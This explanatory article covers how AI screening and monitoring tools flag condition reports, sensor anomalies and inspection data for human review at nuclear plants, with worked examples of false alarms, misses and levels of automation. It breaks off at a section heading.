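# Advisory AI tools in safety-critical regulation and industry: how they flag problems for people to judge, and how to avoid chasing false trends

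## Background: safety reports, corrective action and the four outcomes of a flag

Operators and regulators of hazardous plant collect many written reports, inspection results and maintenance records, and experienced staff spend much of their time reading them. Many operators and regulators now use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out the items in this material that may matter. Such a system is an *advisory tool*, meaning that it informs a person who makes the decision. A *flag* is an item that the tool marks for a person's attention, and the other items it examined are *unflagged items*. A qualified person, the *reviewer*, judges the flag and decides what to do about it. Some flags concern a single record, such as a report of a leaking pump that looks more serious than its writer thought. Others concern a pattern, such as an apparent rise in valve failures over a year.

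An advisory tool's mistakes can matter even though a person makes the final decision. False flags take up time that reviewers could have spent on something else, and a problem the tool misses may never reach a reviewer. How much either mistake matters depends on the work that surrounds the tool. American nuclear plants are a good place to study that work because federal rules require each plant to record and fix its problems, even quite small ones.

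### What the rules require

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's reactors. The NRC glossary entry *Corrective Action Program* defines the term as a utility's system for finding and fixing problems at its plant. The utility judges how much each problem matters for safety, sets priorities, and tracks each problem until someone has dealt with it.

The legal basis is Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations, which sets eighteen criteria for quality assurance at a nuclear plant. Corrective action is the sixteenth, according to the NRC's training slides. The criterion, quoted in What is Nuclear's *Conditions Adverse to Quality*, requires the plant to promptly identify and correct every "condition adverse to quality", including deviations and defective material as well as failures and malfunctions. If a condition is *significant*, the plant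 must also find the cause, act to prevent a repetition, and report the matter to the appropriate level of management. NRC's *§ 72.172 Corrective action*, the parallel rule for spent-fuel storage, sets out the same two tiers.

A modest duty therefore applies to every problem, and somebody has to decide each time whether the more demanding duty, which applies to few, does too. Much of the process exists to make that decision.

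### One report, from filing to closure

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with the utilities, describes the usual steps in *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022). Nuclearn, a company that sells AI tools to nuclear plants, wrote the guide under contract, so it is a more reliable source on how the process works than on how much of it should be automated. Plants name the steps differently and vary somewhat in their order.

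Suppose someone starts an auxiliary feedwater pump, a backup source of water for the steam generators, and finds that it leaks oil (an example based on one of the guide's sample sentences). They write a *condition report*, a record of something that may be wrong, and enter it in the plant's software. Filing these reports is part of everyone's job, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Models For Automated Screening Of Condition Report* describes identifying such issues as both a responsibility and an opportunity for employees. Most of the report is free text, with a few simple fields, such as whether the matter concerns equipment or a procedure. The writer's immediate manager then checks the report for quality and accuracy and assesses how severe the condition seems.

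Screening comes next. At some plants a central committee reads every new report, at others coordinators each handle the reports in their own field, and some plants combine the two approaches. The screeners decide whether the leak is a condition adverse to quality, which group is responsible for it, and what has to happen first, such as an engineering evaluation and a repair order.

They also rank the leak by *significance*, which means its effect on the plant's safety, reliability, output or regulatory standing. According to EPRI, this field usually takes the most effort and discussion. The report's wording may not show whether the leak is a slow drip from a pump that could still run for days or one that would starve the bearings within the hour. Telling which it is can take some knowledge of the pump and of what else is out of service. EPRI says that about 80 percent of reports usually fall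 in the lowest severity level, 19 percent in the middle and 1 percent in the highest. The level of effort, meaning how deeply the plant will investigate, mostly follows from the rank. Managers can still raise it, for example because the same pump leaked last year and they want to prevent a third leak.

The report usually also gets its *trend codes* during screening. These are standard labels that let staff count what reports describe in free text. Some plants write their own, and many take them from the performance objectives of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's own standards body, or of the World Association of Nuclear Operators. One report may carry several codes. For example, a repeat equipment fault found during maintenance would probably get codes for equipment failure, maintenance and repeat issues, and perhaps one for work management. A plant that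 later announces a rise in pump leaks is usually counting codes, so the count depends on how people assigned them.

Meanwhile, engineers assess whether the leak prevented the pump, or could prevent it, from performing its function under the Maintenance Rule (an NRC regulation on the upkeep of important equipment). Regulatory staff determine whether the plant must report the event to the NRC, though few events have to be reported. A group of middle and senior managers then reviews the screeners' work for accuracy, priority and trends.

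The owning group then investigates. For a low-ranked leak, this may just mean that an engineer looks at a seal, but for a significant one the plant must establish the cause. The investigation leads to *corrective actions*, which are tasks for one or more groups to evaluate, repair or further document the condition. A physical repair goes through the plant's work process, which has its own stages of scoping, planning, scheduling and execution. The report closes when the staff have finished the actions.

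### Why staff time is the scarce resource

A typical US nuclear plant records 10,000 or more entries a year, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. NEI's *CAP Intelligent Advisor* says they range from a crack in a sidewalk to conditions that could make operation unsafe. The consultancy Jensen Hughes gives a figure of 10,000 to 20,000. These are round numbers from interested parties, but they fit R&D World's *Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries (MIRACLE)*, which reports that dozens of people at each plant review hundreds of reports every week. The industry's practice is to write up every issue, no matter how small. This is sensible because a plant can act only on what people report, and the person who notices an oil stain often can't tell what it means. But other people then have to sort the reports.

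NEI describes a team of senior staff from several disciplines who spend many hours a week on screening, and adds that the outcome may vary with the reviewers' experience and their familiarity with the issue. An engineer who knows pumps well enough to rank a leak is likely to be the one the plant needs to investigate it. Plants can't easily hire more of these engineers. Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* puts a plant's workforce at more than 500, but Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* reports a shortage of engineers and other technical staff just as power companies want to reopen old reactors and build new ones.

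Reports can also take up staff time after screening. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) broke the plant work process into separate decisions and actions and estimated the human time each one takes. Planning alone accounted for over 42 percent of the total cost. An unimportant report takes only a discussion if the screeners recognize it as unimportant, but if they mistake it for a real problem, investigators, planners and perhaps a maintenance crew also spend time on it.

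Automation is appealing because it could save staff time. Idaho National Laboratory's *MIRACLE* gives each report a confidence score for whether it describes a condition adverse to quality, and its developers promise savings equal to several full-time staff. A plant's actual savings depend on how many of the tool's judgements its staff have to reverse.

### Who oversees the work

The operator's own managers are the first layer of oversight. They supervise the people who file and screen reports, sit on the review group, and must hear of every significant condition and its cause. The NRC, the national regulator, sends inspectors who examine how well the program works as well as individual faults. INPO also evaluates plants and names areas for improvement. EPRI's guide lists trouble with either body, and a loss of trust in the program inside the plant, among the extreme consequences of an automated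 system that makes too many mistakes. If an AI tool misjudges the pump leak, the operator's own people are the first in a position to notice.

### How widely plants and regulators use such tools

By late 2026 these tools are common in American nuclear power. Nearly all of the 94 US reactors had an offer of AI for their operations this year and most accepted, according to an October article in *IEEE Spectrum* that Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes at length. In August the company Atomic Canyon opened its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which it developed with INPO, EPRI and NEI, to the whole fleet. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation Energy, the operator of 21 reactors at 12 plants. Nuclearn claims more than 65 US partners,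 though a partner is not always a working plant: one is a developer of small reactors. Regulators have begun as well. The NRC held a public workshop on September 15 about AI uses that streamline its own operations, and NRC's *Super Intelligence* page says that the agency wants to identify safety trends with the technology. (The title is no claim about capability. An executive order of September 29, 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the NRC treats the two as names for the same systems.)

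These figures count offers and customers, and they combine tools that do different things. NIVA mainly answers questions and finds past events that resemble a present one, so an engineer with a leaking pump can ask what other plants did about theirs. MIRACLE scores incoming reports, as do the screening models that the utility Xcel built for its own plants. Only the scoring tools go through every new report and set some apart, but a search assistant also selects, because the engineer seldom reads records that it doesn't retrieve. Both kinds of tool work on stored documents. *IEEE Spectrum* notes that the language models of Nuclearn and NIVA give their output to humans and are kept well away from running the plant, which is known as *offline use*. Live monitoring is at an earlier stage. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes how regulators,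 operators and technologists from several countries used a mock safety case to study AI that looks for anomalies in real-time plant data, and concluded that the technical justification remained a challenge.

### The four outcomes

For any item a tool examines, there either is or is not a real problem, and the tool either does or does not raise a flag, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Real problem | No real problem |
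|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | True flag | False alarm (false positive) |
| **No flag** | Miss (false negative) | Correct silence |

Suppose the tool looks for threats to nuclear safety. If the oil leak would have disabled the pump, flagging it is a true flag and not flagging it is a miss. Not flagging a cracked sidewalk is a correct silence. EPRI's guide gives an example of a false alarm. A rule that searches for the words "high-pressure safety injection", the name of an emergency cooling system, will also pick out a report that an operator was late to a training session about that system.

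Four measures summarize how often each outcome occurs.

| Measure | Meaning | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real problems that the tool flags | True flags ÷ (true flags + misses) |
| Specificity | Share of harmless items that the tool leaves unflagged | Correct silences ÷ (correct silences + false alarms) |
| Base rate | Share of all examined items that have a real problem | (True flags + misses) ÷ all items |
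| Yield | Share of flags that turn out to be real problems | True flags ÷ (true flags + false alarms) |

Sensitivity and specificity describe the tool, while the base rate describes the plant and its reporting habits and would be the same without the tool. Yield (statisticians call it positive predictive value) depends on all three. Reviewers notice yield most because it determines how often a flag is worth their time. A vendor's sensitivity and specificity figures, however good, are not enough to predict the yield at a particular plant. Lowering the *threshold*, the score above which the tool raises a flag, usually catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms.

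What counts as a "real problem" depends on the question. The same oil leak may be a condition adverse to quality but not an event that the plant must report to the NRC, so flagging it can be correct for one tool and a false alarm for another. The base rates of the two categories also differ greatly. In practice, developers take the right answers from the plant's records of what earlier screeners decided, and EPRI warns that these records contain many inaccuracies and inconsistencies, especially in borderline cases. A tool that agrees with the records nine times in ten may therefore be right more or less often than that.

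EPRI's guide is about systems that make decisions without a person. In its cost estimates, a "false positive" is any decision that the system automates wrongly. That can include letting a serious fault pass, which is a miss in the first table. A "false negative" is a report that the system could have handled correctly but left to people, which mainly takes up their time. A low false negative rate in this sense doesn't show how many real problems went unflagged.

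## How advisory tools produce flags

Advisory tools produce flags in four main ways. They sort individual condition reports into categories, count similar reports over time, compare sensor readings with a model of normal operation, or use a language model to search and compare documents. Each method has its own typical errors, so knowing which one produced a flag helps a reviewer.

### Sorting condition reports into categories

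The simplest way to sort reports is to look for trigger words. Mandelli and Wang, in *A Model-Based Approach to Extract Health Information from Textual Data*, describe an elaborate version. Given a report of an oil puddle near a cooling-water pump, their program parses the grammar, matches the nouns to a diagram of the pump's parts and functions, and uses a list of status words to label the pump as healthy, degraded or anomalous. The negative words include "fail" and "rupture" but also "increase" and "decrease", so a report that vibration decreased after a repair could count against the pump. EPRI warns that hand-written rules consistently break down on real reports and that even simple machine learning nearly always does better. (One utility in its survey nevertheless got its best results by applying rules first and a learned model afterwards.)

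Developers train most screening tools on the plant's own records, using tens of thousands of old condition reports with the screeners' decisions as *labels*, the answers the model should reproduce. The developer must first remove anything staff added after screening, such as investigation findings, because a new report won't contain it. EPRI notes that a model trained with this later information scores well in development and then fails in use.

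*Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues, 2024) describes how Idaho National Laboratory carries out the next steps in MIRACLE, its screening software. The laboratory had data from 39 US reactors, and by 2024 one utility was using MIRACLE as part of its screening tool. Software first cleans the text. It corrects common misspellings, expands abbreviations ("Bkr" becomes "breaker") and can delete employees' names, using a list of about 116,000 names that the team compiled.

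The tool then converts the words into numbers. It can count them, giving more weight to words that are rare in other texts, but counting misses synonyms. "This is an example" and "A demonstration is presented" have similar meanings but share only the word "is". Newer tools therefore use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place words or texts close together if they occur in similar contexts. "Pump", "seal" and "bearing" end up near each other and far from "dog". The training text matters too, since a general-purpose model may place "coolant" near words about cars until someone trains it further on text from nuclear plants.

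Finally, training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the old decisions as closely as possible. The model then gives each new report a *confidence score* between 0 and 1, and the tool flags the report if the score is above the threshold.

Suppose an operator files this report: "Found oil under auxiliary feedwater pump 1B, outboard bearing. Wiped up." Logistic regression, a basic classifier, adds a weight for each term to a starting value and converts the sum *z* into a score with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). The weights below are invented.

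| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 |
| auxiliary feedwater | +1.9 |
| oil | +0.8 |
| bearing | +1.1 |
| wiped up | −0.6 |
| **Sum** | **+0.2** |

The starting value is low because most reports are harmless, and "wiped up" has a negative weight because past screeners usually ranked such reports low. The sum of 0.2 gives a score of 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.30, so the tool flags the report.

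If the operator writes "AFW" and the cleaning step fails to expand it, the sum drops to −1.7 and the score to 0.15, so the same leak goes unflagged. A request to repaint the floor by the auxiliary feedwater pump, where old bearing oil has left a stain, scores 0.69, higher than the leak, unless training has given "repaint" a strongly negative weight.

Neural networks, which take word order and context into account, make fewer of these mistakes. But no classifier can use a fact missing from its input. The operator didn't write how fast the oil was dripping, so the score can't reflect the rate.

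A score of 0.55 should mean that 55 percent of reports with that score describe real problems, but EPRI cautions that scores are almost always somewhat off. A model that fits its training reports too closely tends to give scores near 0 or 1, even for reports it gets wrong. It may also give a confident score to a report unlike anything in its training data, so EPRI recommends a separate check that sends unfamiliar reports to a person.

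Utilities present a tool's suggestions to reviewers in different ways. One utility in EPRI's survey printed the suggested severity, priority and owner on the screening committee's usual report, with an explanation for each. Another filled in the fields of the screening form in advance for the committee to review. Reviewers may not see the probability score in either case, because most corrective action software has no place to store it. A report rated 70 percent likely to describe an equipment problem may therefore appear simply as an equipment problem.

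### How accurate the classifiers are

EPRI's survey, published in 2022, collected results from eight anonymous utilities through questionnaires and public presentations. Three gave no information, and only three reported figures for how accurately their tools screened reports.

| Utility | Approach | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| D | IBM's Watson, first trained on 750 old reports | Adverse to quality or not: 82.8% correct in the pilot, 96.9% after more training. Severity: 75.9%, then 83.1%. Both correct: 62.1%, then 80.0% |
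| E | In-house models based on words, combined with rules | About 79% correct on test data, too low to automate |
| G | In-house neural networks | About 20% of reports bypassed human screening, with no errors in severity |

EPRI estimates from experience that people are right 95 to 99 percent of the time on most such decisions. By that standard, Utility D's tool matched people on the basic question but not on severity. Utility G's perfect result applies only to the one-fifth of its reports that its models scored most confidently, which were probably the easy ones.

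Small error rates also add up across a form. If a tool fills in ten fields and each is right 95 percent of the time, only about 60 percent of forms will be free of errors.

Accuracy can also be misleading. EPRI mentions pilots that attracted interest with an accuracy of 90 percent, although giving the same answer for every report would have scored 88 percent. At Utility A, fewer than 1 percent of some 410,000 reports were significant, so a tool that called them all insignificant would be over 99 percent accurate but miss every significant report. Rare categories are also hard to learn because there are few examples to train on. Al Rashdan and colleagues propose several remedies for this. They also report that plants often abandoned generic tools after a pilot because poor performance had eroded users' trust.

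These results predate the current language models. *A Knowledge Informed Large Language Model Framework* (2025) gives newer figures for a related task, searching 10,928 event records for events, such as a loss of cooling, that could start an accident while a reactor is shut down. A first stage excluded more than 97 percent of the irrelevant events, and a language model then classified the shutdown events with an average accuracy of 95.1 percent. The 97 percent figure is the first stage's specificity, but plant staff would also want to know its sensitivity, because a shutdown event wrongly excluded at that stage never reaches the language model. Idaho National Laboratory advertises that MIRACLE performs 5 percent better than other products but doesn't name the measure.

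### Counting similar reports over time

Several oil leaks in a few months could point to a bad batch of seals, even though a single leak may be unimportant. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) noted that plants still looked for such trends by hand, which limits how many records they can review. To automate this work, a tool has to identify similar reports and count them.

An advisory tool can produce flags using the trend codes that a plant already has. Software has assigned all of Utility G's trend codes since mid-2019. The model ranks the possible codes by probability, but the utility had to choose how many to apply. It let an algorithm try out several rules on users for two weeks, then settled on always applying the top five. A report that concerned only two topics would therefore get three extra codes, and each would add one to that code's count. Later versions could vary the number of codes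 applied.

EPRI recommends automating trend codes first, partly because mistakes in them have minor consequences. People also make these mistakes, at rates that can exceed 25 percent. Although one wrong code does little harm, a trend consists of many codes, and the errors don't cancel out if the software makes the same mistake repeatedly.

A tool can also group reports by meaning, without codes. In a common method called *k-means clustering*, the user chooses the number of groups, and the software picks a center for each. It assigns every report to the nearest center, moves each center to the middle of its reports, and repeats both steps until the centers stop moving. MIRACLE has used another method, latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds topics from words that tend to occur together. When the NRC tried grouping its own inspection reports, topic models based on neural networks seemed to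 do better in early results.

In the oil leak example, suppose the report's embedding has just two numbers, (0.8, 0.3), although real embeddings may contain a thousand. The center of a group of pump oil leaks is at (0.7, 0.2), and the center of a group about bearing wear is at (0.9, 0.7). The distances are 0.14 and 0.41, so the report joins the oil leaks. If the user had asked for fewer groups, oil leaks and water leaks might have shared one, and with more groups, leaks at bearings might have had their own. None of these groupings is wrong, but they produce different counts.

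In the previous six months, the oil-leak group received 3, 2, 4, 3, 2 and 4 reports, an average of three a month. This month it has seven. A tool that flags any month with at least twice the average would flag this one, and the reviewer would see a chart with a sharp rise under a label such as "pump, oil, leak".

The reviewer then opens the seven reports. One is the original leak and another is the next shift's report of the same leak, which the software kept because the wording differed. A third is the request to repaint the floor, and a fourth concerns a forklift that drips oil. Without the repeat, the paint and the forklift, four leaks remain, no more than in two of the earlier months. A reviewer who looked only at the chart would have started an investigation. (Seven separate leaks could still have been a coincidence.)

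The method can also miss a real trend. If half the writers describe the same problem as a leak and the other half as low oil level, the reports may fall into two groups, neither of which grows enough to trigger a flag.

### Comparing sensor data with normal operation

Plants also store long series of measurements, such as flows, pressures and temperatures. These records contain few real failures, so developers often train a model only on normal operation and use it to find readings that don't fit.

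In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (2025), Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues built such a detector at the NRC for a boiling water reactor's recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core. They recorded 46 quantities once per second during about four hours of steady full-power operation on a training simulator. They chose seven of these for the detector: the reactor's power, and the flow and two seal pressures of each of two pumps.

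Their model is an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a short stretch of data into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It learns to rebuild normal data well and should do worse on anything else. The detector uses the *mean squared error*, which is the average of the squared differences between the measured and rebuilt values. In normal operation this error averaged 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The detector raises a flag when the error exceeds a fixed limit.

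The team first set the limit at the largest error in the training data, but the detector was too sensitive and flagged normal operation, so they doubled the limit. The training data contained about 15,000 stretches, so if normal operation continues to vary as before, each new stretch has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of exceeding the old maximum. With one new stretch per second, the original limit would produce about one false alarm every four hours.

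With the new limit, the detector caught the malfunction in all 27 test runs, on average 7.4 seconds after it began. But a higher limit makes small faults harder to detect, because they produce smaller errors.

A second model then named the malfunction, and got all 27 right. It could choose only among six pump faults, so if the detector raises a false alarm, the second model will still name a fault, and the reviewer will get a specific diagnosis of a healthy pump.

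The researchers also tried a seventh fault, a leaking heat exchanger tube. Performance fell because the seven chosen measurements didn't capture the leak well enough, and adding the new fault also affected how the second model handled the original six. They warn that such a system could lead operators to make unnecessary repairs or miss necessary ones. They had not tested it on real plant data or at reduced power, as when a reactor coasts down before refueling. A model trained only at full power might flag this normal operation. In May 2026 the NRC was still developing a possible framework for evaluating this kind of monitoring.

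An alarm alone gives a reviewer little information. In *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe VIPER, a display they developed for the circulating water systems at two plant sites. It shows the diagnosis and its confidence level, the measurements that contributed most, and how current values compare with past ones. It also links to the operating logs, because a sudden change in the readings may simply mean that someone switched off a pump. Automated tools also help inspectors with stored inspection data, such as the electrical scans of steam generator tubes mentioned in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*.

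### Searching and comparing documents with language models

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Al Rashdan and colleagues give the example of a model that continues "the valve is" with "leaking" because that was the most probable word in its training data. The model predicts this word without checking any valve. To base the output on actual records, developers use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds passages related to the user's question, often by comparing embeddings, and the model writes an answer from them.

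The NRC's own tool, SimplifAI, combines retrieval and generation. It launched in August 2025, runs on an OpenAI model and draws its answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* lists it as deployed and describes the agency's AI as a support tool that doesn't replace professional judgment.

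The agency builds versions for particular jobs, which it calls *companions*. Each has a system message with rules and goals, a curated collection of documents, and a set of prompts for staff to use. Nakanishi, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, describes two companions for reviewing applications to run a reactor at higher power. Such a review spans about 120 technical areas and 17 of the agency's branches. The project manager's companion checks whether an application covers the required elements. It can also sort the application's sections into three bins for the NRC's graded approach to review, and it outputs a table with the bin, an explanation and the criterion applied. The technical reviewers' companion, which staff were testing on current applications, compares an application with precedents and with questions that the NRC asked earlier applicants. Nakanishi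 gives no error rates for either companion.

Applicants may start using similar tools. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (2025) is about drafting requests to change a plant's license.

NIVA, the industry's assistant, searches past events, and the ones that it returns are in effect its flags.

Mistakes can happen at either step. Suppose a project manager asks whether an application covers cooling of the spent fuel pool at the higher power. It does, in an attachment, but the search returns only passages from the main text, so the model writes that the application doesn't address pool cooling. If nobody catches this false alarm, the NRC will ask the company for something it has already sent. If the application instead covers cooling only at the old power level, the model may misread that passage and report that the requirement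 is met, which is a miss. The model may also invent a passage, such as a temperature limit that is common in such applications but absent from this one, and then flag the application for exceeding it.

Some of the earlier questions used for comparison may no longer be worth asking, and Nakanishi says the NRC is reconsidering which ones are necessary today. Until it decides, the tool will tend to flag whatever past reviewers asked about, much as a classifier of condition reports reproduces past screeners' habits.

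The wording of the prompt largely determines what these tools flag, and there is usually no numerical threshold to adjust. Al Rashdan and colleagues found that changes in wording can affect how language models classify reports. The NRC's use of vetted prompts should at least make results more consistent between users. VIPER, which also includes a language model, colors the model's answers according to a score for factual support, so users can see which statements to doubt.

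A reviewer can check some of these flags quickly. If the tool flags a pressure in one section as wrong, the reviewer can open that section and look. A flag that something is missing from the application is much harder to check, because the reviewer may have to search the whole application, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

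## When a tool informs and when it decides

The NRC describes its AI as a support tool, and the output of Nuclearn's and NIVA's language models also goes to people. Such a tool is advisory for the items it shows someone, but may not be for the rest. If it screens 300 condition reports and flags 20, a reviewer judges those 20, but it is less clear who has judged the other 280. A definition of "advisory" therefore has to apply to individual items as well as to the software.

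### Four stages of automation

Automation researchers met this difficulty long before language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to fully. For the leaking pump, the stages look roughly like this.

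| Stage | What a person does by hand | What a tool might do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Opens each new report | Selects which reports a person sees |
| Analyzing information | Works out what the leak means for the pump | Scores the report at 0.55 |
| Selecting a decision | Ranks the leak and chooses a response | Proposes a severity level |
| Acting | Orders a repair or closes the report | Closes the report |

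Most tools that plants use today work at the first two stages, before the decision, but they can still affect it. Parasuraman and his colleagues distinguish two ways of automating the first stage. *Highlighting* marks some items and leaves the rest in view, while *filtering* shows the person only the selected items. Screeners can still notice other reports if a tool highlights the pump leak among 300 of them, but if it filters the reports, they can't notice anything it left out, however good their judgment is at the third stage.

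The paper uses a ten-step scale for the decision stage. At the first step, the computer offers no help. Over the next three, it offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At the fifth step, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth, it does so unless the person objects within a limited time. At the tenth, it acts without regard to the person.

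The difference between the fifth and sixth steps is easy to overlook. Suppose a screening committee receives a list of 40 reports that the tool proposes to close. The reports might close only when the committee signs the list, or they might close on Friday unless somebody objects. The list may look the same on screen either way, but under the second procedure the reports close even if the committee is too busy to meet.

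### What "advisory" means

A tool is *advisory* for an item if a qualified person judges that item before anything follows from the tool's output, has enough information and time to do so, and is free to reach a different conclusion. The tool *decides* the item if its output settles what happens next without such a judgment. (Deciding in this sense requires no intention. A thermostat decides when the heating comes on.)

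The definition is stricter than the usual phrase "a human in the loop". Somebody has to consider the item, and having access to it or signing it off isn't enough. A supervisor who approves 200 completed forms in ten minutes spends three seconds on each, which is too short to read a report, let alone disagree with it. The definition doesn't cover how often reviewers who do have time simply follow the tool, which has to be measured by experiment.

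Leaving an item unflagged can also be a decision, if it means that nobody looks at an item that somebody would otherwise have checked. For example, a tool might reread ten years of closed reports in search of old pump leaks. Screeners judged all of those reports when they came in, so any report the tool passes over has still had its usual check. But if the plant runs the same software before the screeners see the reports and lets them skip whatever it doesn't flag, each skipped report loses a check that it used to get.

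Nobody considered this particular leak, so the tool made the decision, even though people chose the tool and set its threshold. Those people decided only how many misses to accept across thousands of reports. Engineers also choose the limits at which a reactor protection system shuts down the reactor, but that doesn't make the shutdown advisory. The plant relies on the protection system because engineers have designed and tested it to work without anyone's approval. A tool that decides items needs similar design and testing, because no reviewer will catch its mistakes.

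### Offline, advisory and low-consequence

An AI tool in a nuclear plant can be offline, advisory or low-consequence, and it can have any of these properties without the others, though discussions tend to conflate them. An *offline* tool works on stored records or data, and its output has no path to act on the plant. An *advisory* tool flags items for people to judge. A *low-consequence* tool is one whose wrong outputs could do little harm.

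| Use | Offline | Advisory | Low-consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing reports of cracked sidewalks without review | Yes | No | Yes |
| Screening stored scans of reactor parts so that analysts read only what it flags | Yes | Only for flagged scans | No |
| Warning operators of odd readings in live data from a safety pump | No | Yes | No |
| Suggesting which turbine maintenance to drop | Yes | Yes | Apparently |

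The last row comes from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators. In their example, an AI system analyzes maintenance data from a plant's turbine and determines whether staff can do some of the work less often. A mistake can affect safety as well as cost money, even though the turbine isn't a safety system. A poorly maintained turbine is more likely to trip (shut down) unnecessarily, which also trips the reactor and places a demand on its safety systems. The software affects the plant only through the maintenance schedule, and an offline tool's effects are always indirect in this way.

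For this reason the three regulators chart autonomy and the significance of failure on separate axes, which gives four regions. The third contains tools that leave people in charge but could significantly affect safety if they failed, such as software that helps to design or maintain safety systems. People have time to verify the output before anyone acts on it, and the regulators consider a robust verification process necessary because an undetected error could do serious harm. Flags are easier to verify than the records the tool did not flag, because a flag gives the verifier something to look at.

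### How regulators grade autonomy

The NRC had earlier put both properties on a single scale. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 lists what it calls notional levels of AI and autonomy.

| Level | Who decides | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | Plant uses no AI |
| 1: Insight | People, with assistance from a machine | Optimization, operational guidance or office automation that would not affect plant safety, security or control |
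| 2: Collaboration | People, whose decisions a machine augments | Recommendations that could affect safety, security or control; a person vets them and carries them out |
| 3: Operation | Machine, under human supervision | Decisions and operations that could affect safety, security or control |
| 4: Fully autonomous | Machine alone | Operation, control and adaptation without human intervention |

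Higher levels may need more regulatory scrutiny because they rely less on people. But Level 2 differs from Level 1 mainly in what is at stake. Software that proposes severities for reports about sidewalks would be at Level 1, and it would move to Level 2 if the plant let it do the same for emergency pumps. At Level 3, the stakes are the same as at Level 2, but people have a smaller role.

Aviation has a similar scale. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates assistance to people (Level 1) from teaming between people and AI (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3). A Level 1A tool helps a person gather and analyze information, and a Level 1B tool helps them choose a decision. At Level 2A, the system carries out decisions under the user's direction, and the user keeps full authority. At Level 2B, the user and the system share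 the work, and the user has only partial authority.

Both scales grade a tool by what happens to the output it shows people. An inspection tool that flags suspicious scans for an analyst would probably be 1A on EASA's scale or Level 2 on the NRC's, because the analyst checks every flag. For the scans it doesn't flag, the tool may be closer to the NRC's Level 3, where the machine decides and a person supervises. Most screening tools are at two levels at once in this way, but neither scale provides for that.

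### A tool that screens data: Ringhals

In 2025 the Swedish utility Vattenfall used a screening tool of this sort at two units of its Ringhals plant. The steel lid of a pressurized water reactor has 60 to 80 *penetrations*, small openings through which metal tubes enter the reactor. Inspectors look for cracks by moving an ultrasonic probe over the inside surface of each penetration and recording the echoes. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) compares the recordings from one lid to four miles of data, where signs of a flaw might take up a quarter of an inch, or about one part in a million. Analysts read this data in shifts around the clock while the reactor is out of service. An estimate prepared for the NRC puts the work at 90 minutes per penetration, or 90 to 120 hours per lid. EPRI built the tool partly because tired people make mistakes at this work.

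EPRI trained its model on scans from canceled or decommissioned components and added artificial flaws for variety. After qualification it froze the model, so that the same data always gives the same output. In field trials, the tool flagged about 3 percent of the data on average, even though the developers had tuned it to favor detection over a low number of false alarms. At that rate an analyst would have some 630 feet to read instead of four miles. (The trials took place before Ringhals, for which EPRI Journal gives no flag rate.)

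Vattenfall wanted the tool to be the primary means of examination, screening all the data before an analyst saw any. Leif Esp, the EPRI manager who worked with the utility, thought this "kind of an aggressive first step". Sweden requires new inspection methods to pass two tests on *mockups*, metal samples with known flaws. Inspectors may study the samples before the open test, but in the blind test they don't know where the flaws are. The tool had to find every known flaw in the blind samples before the analysts could start their part of the test, and it did. The analysts then examined the samples with the flagged areas marked and the whole dataset available, and all passed.

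During the first outage, the analysts didn't trust the model and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything. In the second outage, the utility made full use of the tool from the start, and the examination took less time.

In those first days the tool was purely advisory, because an analyst judged all the data, flagged or not. To the extent that analysts then stopped rereading unflagged data, the tool began to decide whether that data showed a problem. The model was frozen, so inspecting the software could not have revealed this change. EPRI counts such uses as keeping analysts in the loop, and the analysts could open any scan, but they would miss a crack in a scan that none of them opened.

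The Swedish tests suit a tool in this position because the tool had to succeed alone before anyone could help it. A perfect score is stronger evidence when the test includes more flaws, but EPRI Journal doesn't report how many there were. A tool that misses one flaw in ten on average would still find every flaw about 35 percent of the time in a test with 10 flaws, and about 4 percent of the time in a test with 30. The mockups also contain only the kinds of flaw that people thought to include.

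The analysts' own double-checking is weaker evidence than it sounds, because real flaws are so rare that several days of data may contain none. In that case, the analysts would have found nothing amiss even with a tool that misses half of all flaws. Their confidence may well have been justified, but the evidence for it is the blind test.

### A classifier that closes or routes reports

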